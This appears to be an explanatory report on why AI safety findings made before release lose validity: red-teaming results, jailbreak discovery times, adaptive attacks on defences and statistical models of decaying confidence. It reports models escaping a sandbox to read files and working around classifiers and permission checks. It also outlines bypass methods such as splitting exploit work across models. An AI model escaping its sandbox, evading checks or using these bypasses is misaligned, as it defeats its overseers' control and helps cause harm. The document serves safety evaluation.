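# Why safety findings made before an AI system's release stop holding, and when to test again

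## What a safety finding before release claims, and how it can stop holding

AI companies test their systems for safety before release. The result is a finding, such as "harmful requests succeed in under 1% of attempts". Findings help a company decide whether to release a system, to whom, and with what protections. The company keeps relying on these findings after release, while it adjusts the system, users bring new tasks to it, and attackers look for ways around its protections.

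Assurance is the justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe, given the evidence available at a date. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, stress that this confidence is a property of the evidence the decision maker has, not of the system. Assurance can therefore fall or rise while the system stays the same.

### What developers test

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document of test results, with each of its Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one language model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted organisations.

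Some of the tests measure dangerous capabilities, meaning how much harm the model could help cause if nothing restrained it. Several use a "helpful-only" version without the usual safety training, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Specialists rate its help with chemical and biological weapons scenarios on a scale from 0 to 4. In a hacking test, the model wrote working exploits against a stripped-down version of Firefox's engine in 245 of 250 trials.

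Other tests check safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as refusal training, filters or account bans. To test refusals, Anthropic sends the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and measures the share of answers that do not help with the harm. It also sends harmless requests on sensitive subjects, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests but be useless.

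A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Developers look for both through red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, the testers got an exploit by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and leaving the critical steps to a weaker model. The safeguards they faced included safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller models that flag or block harmful requests and outputs.

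Models also work as agents, using tools to run code, browse or send email. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or email. Testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts confirmed to have succeeded. They also look for misbehaviour that no attacker prompted. Monitoring of Anthropic's internal use detected the model working around classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

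### How results become a decision

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, keeps separate records of the test result, the assessment of what it supports, and the decision to deploy. Moving from one to the next takes judgement. When Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run a covert influence campaign, the score fell within the range it associates with its higher risk tier. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, because the model had nearly reached the top of the scale and the campaign's targets were simulated users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next version's card, complains that such threshold assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

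Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It released the model with extra protections, including real-time classifiers, controls on who gets exemptions from the classifiers, and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. The case for release therefore depends on findings about both the model and its safeguards, and it becomes weaker if the safeguards become less effective.

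A safety case sets out this reasoning in full. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. It states objectives, such as a yearly chance below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. It then gives arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and whoever decides on release reads it, starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe. In the paper's sketch of a sample case, the scope allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software that people build around a model. Once progress uses up the allowances in the scope, the developer must prepare a new case.

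Safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers maintain them from the start of development until a system is retired. This is hard to do for AI because there is so much operational data, the argument must be revised whenever behaviour changes, and common standards and tools are lacking, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). Critics also say that a safety case can give false assurance, since a good one is difficult to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

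Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to the format. Its section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings presents its argument as eight numbered claims and lists its own limitations. Outside review of that section was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation group METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but redacted nothing.

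### The anatomy of a finding

People usually share safety findings in a short form. In full, a finding is that a configured system fails at no more than a stated rate, on specified inputs, against attackers with a specified knowledge and budget, as of a given date. A configured system is a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory and safeguards.

One result from the Fable 5.1 card shows why each part matters. The testing firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker called Shade, which plants malicious instructions in coding tasks. Written out, the finding is as follows. Claude Fable 5.1, with extended thinking on and with probes that inspect incoming material for planted instructions, worked through 40 coding scenarios. Its opponent had trained on those same scenarios against earlier Claude models and had 200 attempts at each. As of 1 September 2026, 2.05% of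 attempts succeeded. Anthropic also published results with individual parts changed:

| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| The finding as stated | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Probes switched off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, probes on | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, probes off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Another model (Claude Opus 5), original attacker, probes on | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
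| Computer-use tasks instead of coding, probes on | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

When a classifier flags a request, Fable passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This is uncommon in ordinary use. At the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. In the coding test without probes, however, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The test's finding about Fable 5.1 is therefore largely about Opus 4.8, and it could change if Anthropic replaced the fallback model or adjusted the classifier, even if Fable 5.1 stayed the same.

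Safety results also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer product, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.53% of harmful requests. Through the programming interface with no system prompt, the figure was 94.67%, roughly eleven times as many failures. A company that builds its own product on the model cannot assume it will match the claude.ai figure. Many published findings also come from tests that deliberately leave out production safeguards, such as the tests of malicious agent use in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. These findings describe the underlying model better than they describe what customers use.

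The risk implied by a per-attempt success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. Two per cent of attempts succeeded, but an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario got through at least once in 18 of 40 scenarios, or 45%. However, Anthropic points out that real attackers usually cannot practise on the exact target, and that they risk detection with each attempt, so the test may overstate what they would achieve.

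"No more than this rate" is also a stronger claim than a measured percentage, because it requires an upper bound on the true rate. If a system fails in none of *n* independent trials, the standard bound, given by Srivastava, is that its true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) with 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of 10% takes 29 trials without a failure, a limit of 1% takes 299, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. Repeated attempts by one attacker at the same 40 scenarios are not independent, so thousands of them support a much looser bound than the same number of independent trials would.

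Finally, the date of a finding determines which model, safeguards and attackers it covers. Anthropic released the next version ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Three events that people call decay

Sometimes a finding stops holding because the system changed. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to cut false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Any earlier measurement of those blocks therefore described a configuration no longer in service. Such changes can come quickly. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 two days after publishing it, partly because it described the initial version of one set of safeguards.

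When part of a system changes, only the tests that depend on that part need to be repeated. Whoever made the change knows when it happened, so retesting can start at once. Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that a change to one component invalidates only the evidence that relied on it. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves decisions.

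A finding can also stop holding when the system hasn't changed, because attackers learn new techniques and users take the system into situations that the testers never tried. The two Shade attackers give a rough idea of how much a stronger attacker can matter. Against the same model, with the same scenarios and probes, the attacker with longer and more varied training succeeded 12.80% of the time, compared with 2.05% for the other. Developers can't detect such changes from their own change logs, so they have to watch how people use and attack the system and repeat their tests with current attacks. Rerunning the old attacks would mostly reproduce the old result, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

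In other cases the finding was wrong from the start, and later use or closer inspection revealed it. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. In a more serious case, an outside partner saw Fable 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) to read files outside. The partner then looked back and found that Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but its internal evaluations had not caught it. After other incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Such an estimate could change without older models becoming any worse, because the company had learned more about them.

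When a test misses a problem, the developer has to find out why and fix the test, since rerunning it unchanged would repeat the mistake. The developer then has to re-examine other findings from the same method, including those for older models still in use. After the sandbox incident, Anthropic added measurements of sandbox escapes to its automated audit.

It is not always clear which of these events has happened. Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 next month. The statement that Trajectory Labs found none in 74 hours would still be true. If the technique would have worked in September, the statement that none existed would have been false all along. The statement that no moderately skilled attacker could find one might have been true in September and become false as attack tools improved. The first statement is narrow enough to stay true whatever attackers find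 later, but a release decision usually depends on one of the broader two, which can fail.

### How assurance can grow

Release also produces evidence that earlier tests could not. Srivastava and Sah argue that new evidence should lower confidence if it reveals a hidden problem, but not if it is consistent with earlier evidence. On this view, time alone does not reduce confidence in a system that people continue to test and watch.

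Developers continue to test. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe bug bounties on the company's biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. They also describe an automated red-teaming system, completed in October, that was meant to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. The developer can patch each weakness that this work uncovers.

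A long record of safe use can also add to assurance, since a popular product handles far more requests than any laboratory test. But the bound for clean trials applies only if those requests resemble the ones that matter and somebody would have noticed a failure. Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, logs each time a clinician overrides it, and monitors for drift. The other has only the accuracy figure. Further months of use will strengthen the first hospital's case much more than the second's. A record of safe use gives even less assurance against deliberate attacks, because an attacker who finds one working method can repeat it.

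A patch needs its own evidence, because a fix for one danger can weaken protection against another. As Srivastava puts it, "every intervention is a new claim". In the original Shade coding test without probes, attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 0.3% against the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic attributes almost all of this gap to the classifier that guards against hacking misuse, which was passing Fable's requests to an older model that was easier to hijack.

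## How confidence in a finding falls with time and use

A safety finding can become less reassuring simply because many people use the system. A test covers hundreds or thousands of inputs, while a popular product answers millions of requests a day, so failures too rare to appear in the test turn up in use. A finding can also become false over time, because each month may bring new attacks, new kinds of use or new versions of the model.

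### What a clean test allows at scale

The rule of three approximates the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate as 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure, provided *n* is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. After 300 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be about 1%.

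If an AI system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. At a million uses a day, that would mean about 1,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

The figure of 1,000 is an upper limit, and the likely number is lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits in later calculations to be conservative can backfire. They recommend stating what one believed before the test and using the full range of uncertainty in the decision. The estimate depends a good deal on that starting belief. If a tester starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 3,000 clean tests give an expected rate of 1 in 3,002, or about 333 failures a day. Another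 standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 167.

Many tests also ask the model each question only once, although language models choose their words partly at random and can answer differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its default answer to each request, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, a difference that a single-answer test would have missed.

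Innocent rewording could also make a harmful answer more likely. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully, but one paraphrase of the question raised the chance to 19%. These models lacked the classifiers that protect many commercial products, so their failure rates do not apply to those products. Scale still matters for those products, because a system that fails once in a million queries will fail about once a day if it receives a million a day.

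### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such failures from a small test. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour in one answer, then extrapolate from the queries with the highest probabilities. If a model refuses a query 9,999 times in 10,000, the query looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is 0.01%.

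A test with 1,000 queries shows roughly how high the elicitation probability is for the riskiest query in 100 and the riskiest in 1,000, but the developer wants to know about the riskiest in 100,000. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect these points to lie near a straight line, and the forecast extends that line to rarer queries.

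A straight line on this scale means that the exponent shrinks by the same proportion whenever the number of queries grows tenfold, so the danger grows much faster than the number of queries. Suppose, for example, that the riskiest query in a hundred has a 10⁻⁹ chance of success and the riskiest in a thousand has a 10⁻⁶ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third each time, so the riskiest query in 10,000 would have a 10⁻⁴ chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one chance in 460.

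To check the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models, 72% did. About 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

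Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many samples. Angell and colleagues later matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They steered the model's internal activity to create a version that often gives harmful answers, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. Their method requires access to the model's weights.

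The forecasts also assume that queries in use resemble those in the test and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

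A test set can produce this error by missing a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million defeats the model, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in use will contain about 100. The line then describes only the common kinds of prompt, and the test data don't reveal the gap. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sets of prompts can be nearly identical by standard overall measures and still differ enormously in their riskiest cases, so a developer cannot rule out the problem by showing that test prompts resemble real ones on average. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that changing the prompts substantially changed estimates of how often twelve models would use extreme amounts of resources.

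In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers have a new model respond in real conversations taken from earlier models' users and count how often it misbehaves. In 11 cases, the rate of a category of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. In 8 of them, the simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was. Failure rates on public WildChat prompts also predicted those in OpenAI's own products, with 95% of predictions within a factor of about eleven. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but a forecast of 100 failures a day could still mean 1,100. Past conversations also can't include attacks that nobody has yet invented.

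### Adding the effect of time

Srivastava and Sah offer a simple formula for how confidence falls as evidence ages:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ · e^(−*λt*)

Here *C*₀ is the confidence at the time of the test, *t* is the time since then, and *λ* is a decay rate that depends on the system and its setting. They call the formula "illustrative rather than derived" and note that real decay is often discontinuous.

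The formula also has a flaw, because it runs to zero. Srivastava and Sah themselves state that, without renewal, confidence should approach the level that someone would have with no evidence at all. That level is seldom zero. A person who had never seen a safety test of a spell-checker would still have some confidence that it was safe to use. Writing *C*∅ for the no-evidence level, a corrected formula is:

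*C*(*t*) = *C*∅ + (*C*₀ − *C*∅) · e^(−*λt*)

Suppose confidence starts at 0.95, the no-evidence level is 0.30 and *λ* is 0.16 a month. After a year, the original formula gives 0.14 and the corrected one gives 0.40.

The corrected formula can be derived by treating confidence as a probability. Let *S*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*) be the probability that the finding still holds at time *t*. If it does, the original confidence is justified. If it has lapsed unnoticed, the old evidence is worthless and confidence should fall to the no-evidence level. Averaging the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, gives the corrected formula.

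Any of several causes can end a safety finding, just as different diseases can end a life. Statisticians use a competing-hazards model for such cases. Each cause has a hazard rate, roughly the chance per month that it ends the finding, given that the finding has held so far. If the causes act independently, the decay rate is the sum of their hazard rates.

In an invented example, new attacks invalidate a finding at a rate of 0.06 per month, changes in use at 0.02, model updates at 0.05 and new tools at 0.03, for a total of 0.16. The probability that the finding still holds then halves every 4.3 months (ln 2 / 0.16) and falls to 15% after a year. If the developer froze the model, the total would fall to 0.11, but the half-life would rise only to 6.3 months because the other three causes would remain.

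A constant rate describes attacks reasonably well, since one may succeed on any day. Model updates arrive on particular dates, and the probability that a finding still holds drops on those dates. If a finding survives each update with probability 0.95, it survives twelve with probability 0.95¹², or about 0.54. The overall probability is the probability of surviving the steady causes multiplied by the probability of surviving each update so far.

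With twelve similar updates a year, the jumps and the smooth rate of 0.05 give almost the same confidence at the end of the year. They differ when one update is much larger than the rest. An overhaul with only an even chance of preserving the finding lowers confidence as much as 13 or 14 routine updates, but in one day. An average monthly rate would spread that loss over the year and leave people overconfident right after the overhaul.

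### Whether the causes are independent

A major release may bring a new model and new tools on the same day, and attract attackers who want to be the first to break it. Adding the rates can then give a total that is too high or too low. If the new tools break only findings that the model update would have broken anyway, the total counts the same losses twice. But a new tool may also give attackers a new route, which raises the rate for attacks above the one used in the sum. The table shows how much such changes matter in the invented example.

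| Assumption | Total monthly rate | Half-life of the probability that the finding holds |
|---|---|---|
| All four causes are independent | 0.16 | 4.3 months |
| Every lapse due to tools coincides with one due to an update | 0.13 | 5.3 months |
| New tools double the rate for attacks | 0.22 | 3.2 months |

The calculation for twelve updates also assumes that each update has the same chance of breaking the finding, regardless of how many it has already survived. Some findings are probably sturdier than others. Suppose half survive each update with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.91. The average at the first update is still 0.95, but 60% survive all twelve, rather than 54%. Most of the survivors are the sturdier findings, so a finding that has already survived many updates is more likely than a new one to survive the next.

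The effects of updates can also accumulate, because each one moves the model a little further from the version the developer tested. If the survival probability starts at 0.95 and falls by one percentage point with each update, 26% of findings survive all twelve updates. A developer can learn which pattern applies only by repeating the same test after successive updates.

Independence is just as doubtful for safeguards that back each other up. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if they had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another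 to fail. The same could happen with AI safeguards. If refusal training and a classifier each miss 1% of harmful requests, together they may miss far more than the 0.01% expected under independence, because a well-disguised request is hard for both.

### Why use can also raise confidence

The theory of software reliability suggests that confidence in a program should instead rise with use. People who run a program find its faults and repair them, so it fails less often. A long run without failure is also evidence that few serious faults remain.

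Suppose an observer with no prior opinion about a program has watched it run for time *t*₀ without failure. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the chance of it running for a further time *t* without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After a year without failure, the odds of another such year are even. To be 95% confident that the program won't fail in the coming month, the observer needs to have seen nineteen months without failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) also finds that confidence grows with failure-free operation, even under cautious assumptions about the observer's starting beliefs.

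This kind of evidence accumulates slowly. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, we would have to observe a system run for a billion hours without failure to give it even odds of running another billion without failure. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that testing alone cannot establish such reliability, and that very high confidence would need strong grounds for it before the test. They also stress that a result applies only to the environment in which the program ran.

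Repairing faults makes a system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

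Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, turned this pattern into a mathematical bound. Suppose a program starts with *N* faults, and one of them causes failures at a rate *λ*. The chance that this fault goes unnoticed for a time *T* is e^(−*λT*), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is *λ*e^(−*λT*). A frequent fault contributes little, because somebody has almost certainly found and removed it. A very rare fault also contributes little, because it seldom causes a failure. The worst case is *λ* = 1/*T*, where the contribution is 1/(e*T*). Adding up all the faults gives:

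failure rate after time *T* ≤ *N*/(e*T*)

A program that starts with 100 faults fails at most about once every 27 hours after 1,000 hours of use, and at most about once every 272 hours after 10,000. To calculate this bound, engineers need to estimate the number of faults, but not how often each causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the bound to be too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten for most realistic programs. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most of the observed times to failure were longer than the minimum the bound predicted.

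The bound depends on three assumptions: the pattern of use stays the same, someone detects and corrects each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and a correction leaves the other faults unaffected. Small departures from these assumptions weaken the bound only to a limited extent. If a fix introduces a new fault, time in use is counted from zero for that fault. If a fault has to cause *d* failures before anyone diagnoses it, the bound becomes *d* times larger.

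A lasting change in use lowers confidence more. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, analyses a toy program with two branches, where 99% of the test runs took one branch. If users later divide evenly between the branches, the bound on the failure rate rises seventeenfold, although the code is the same. Bishop also shows field data from a commercial product whose reliability dropped suddenly after about five weeks, and suggests that this may mark the move from trials to full use. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, adjust the bound for a difference between testing and actual use. Such an adjustment requires some idea of what the new use will be.

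### What an adaptive attacker changes

If people use a system in a stable way, a fault that has gone unnoticed for a long time must be one that users rarely trigger. Use does not stay stable when there is an adaptive attacker, who adjusts to whatever the system blocks, searches for the input that triggers the fault, and then repeats that input at will.

Suppose a particular wording defeats the safeguards, and ordinary users hit on it once in ten million requests. At a million requests a day, it causes one failure every ten days. If an attacker discovers the wording and sends it 1,000 times a day, it causes 1,000 failures a day, even though the system is unchanged and has no new faults. Years of ordinary use would have given almost no warning of this increase.

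Attackers also undermine the assumption that somebody removes each fault when it first causes a failure. Customers may complain about wrong answers, but attackers have good reason not to report useful ones. If an attacker succeeds 500 times before the developer notices, the bound is 500 times larger, even before accounting for the change in use. How long a bypass keeps working therefore matters as well as how many exist.

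The theory fits language models poorly even without an attacker, because retraining a model to refuse one request can change its behaviour on others, and because it is hard to define a single fault. Bishop and Bloomfield mention the extreme case of a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults, whose failure rate never improves however long people test and repair it. Jailbreaks may be closer to this case than to a list of 31 bugs, since an attacker can reword a blocked request in countless ways.

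Red-teaming and bug bounties come closer to what the theory assumes, because the people who find faults report them. Repeated rounds of search and repair can then raise confidence that the system will withstand attack, at least by people with skill and resources similar to the testers'.

A year without signs of a lapse should reassure a developer more if a lapse would probably have been noticed. In the invented example with four causes, the finding has a 15% chance of still holding after a year without monitoring. If the developer monitors the system, never gets false alarms and has seen no sign of a lapse, that probability depends on how often monitoring would reveal one. It is 94% if monitoring would reveal a lapse 99 times in 100, and 46% if it would do so four times in five. For a secret attack that monitoring would catch only one time in ten, it is 16%, barely higher than without monitoring.

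## How attackers find new bypasses after release

In the hypothetical example, new attacks were the most likely of the four causes to make a finding stop holding. Developers also have the least control over them, because attackers choose their own methods and timing.

### The cycle of bypass and patch

People start probing a system as soon as a developer releases it. Some want to misuse it, but many are security researchers, hobbyists or employees of other companies. Eventually somebody finds a bypass, usually a jailbreak. If they publish it, others copy and improve it. Once the developer learns of the bypass, it changes a classifier or the model to block it. Attackers then look for variants the patch doesn't cover, and the cycle starts again.

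Jailbreaks spread easily because people share them openly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built for the research nonprofit FAR.AI using techniques gathered from published papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers. The researchers adapted most of these techniques instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have patched any exact wording that had circulated widely. The adapted versions worked hundreds of times against two of the four leading models in the main comparison. A patch can therefore stop an attack as published without stopping variations on the same idea.

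Developers also can't patch a bypass until they learn about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot patch the copies people already have.

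Before launching GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, OpenAI went through several rounds of testing with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system in response, and AISI attacked it again. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

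### Why a test team cannot stand in for the public

A limited number of people test a system for a limited time before release, but afterward anyone can look for bypasses for as long as the system is in service.

Suppose that finding a particular jailbreak takes 5,000 hours of expert work on average, and that each hour is equally likely to succeed. A team that spends 1,000 hours on the system before release has an 18% chance of finding it. After release, 10,000 people each spend five hours a month trying, and each of their hours is a twentieth as likely to succeed as an expert's. Together they do the equivalent of 2,500 expert hours a month. They have a 39% chance of finding the jailbreak in the first month and a 78% chance of finding it within three months.

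The numbers are invented, and they leave out differences between the people who try. Members of one team tend to share methods and habits, so their second thousand hours may repeat much of the work of the first. A crowd is more likely to include someone with an unusual idea. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked AI systems protected by various defences. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants, taken together, succeeded every time.

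Professional testers have advantages that the public lacks. OpenAI let outside testers of GPT-5.6 read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediately showed them which of their messages the classifiers had flagged. A real attacker sees neither, and may lose an account for attempting a bypass. An hour of such testing could be worth far more than twenty hours of an outsider's time. But later attackers can build on everything earlier ones have published, and they may have better tools than anyone had during the test.

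### Why fixed lists of known attacks overstate safety

Many developers and researchers test a defence by running a list of known attacks against it. This takes little effort and lets them compare systems. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each one. Most of these defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

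Two defences that try to keep a model focused on its user's instructions let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a standard list, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, from 2% to 96%. They got past the most resistant of four separate detection programs 71% of the time.

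Lists of known attacks mislead partly because developers see them while building their defences. A defence trained or tuned on known attacks may learn to recognise those attacks and little else. Nasr and colleagues argue that in other uses of machine learning, a system overfitted to known cases can still be partly useful, but that developers cannot count on this for a defence, because real attacks will inevitably differ from those on the list.

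 The lists also age. They contain attacks that worked on earlier models, which companies have since had time to block.

These results show that a low score on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence about attackers who adapt. They do not mean that attackers get past commercial products 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues gave themselves plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how much an attacker would have to spend. They also chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. Most of the 12 defences were research proposals, whereas large AI companies combine several safeguards and ban accounts for misuse.

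### Attack methods written by AI

AI systems can now do some of this adapting. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a library of more than 30 existing attack programs and asked them to write better ones. The agents wrote a program, tested it, studied the result and tried again, up to about 100 times in a run.

One target was an open model from OpenAI that screens messages for harmful content. On 40 requests the agents had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing program succeeded 47.5% of the time, while the best new programs from two separate runs succeeded 75% and 80%. The other target was the larger version of Meta SecAlign, where the success rate rose from 82% to 100%. The agents had developed this second attack on smaller, unrelated models and did not adjust it for Meta SecAlign.

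The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing methods, and they did much worse without the library. Their programs also needed full access to the target's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for models such as Claude or GPT. But the experiment shows that attackers can get more done in an hour without learning anything. A tool that doubled how much the 10,000 people in the example got done per hour would raise the chance of a discovery in the first month from 39% to 63%.

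AISI has also introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems, so automation is not limited to open models.

### How much expert time a bypass takes

Testers nearly always find a bypass, so how long they take is more informative than whether they succeed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of this testing. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The forbidden answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

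AISI compared how long it took to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

Stronger safeguards on one subject may not extend to others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Companies often build classifiers for a single subject, and these don't protect against requests on other subjects. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

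More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work companies put into their defences. A developer can't assume that a more capable successor will resist attacks better.

In a more recent test of cyber safeguards, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the safeguards as they were before those updates.

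Finding a bypass took six hours for hacking in 2026 and seven for biology in 2025, but these times do not show a trend because the models and the requests were different. Davies calls the time taken "a pretty rough metric". It also depends on the attackers' skill, which improves with practice, so if the same team gets better and still needs seven hours, the safeguards have improved too.

### What a bypass costs

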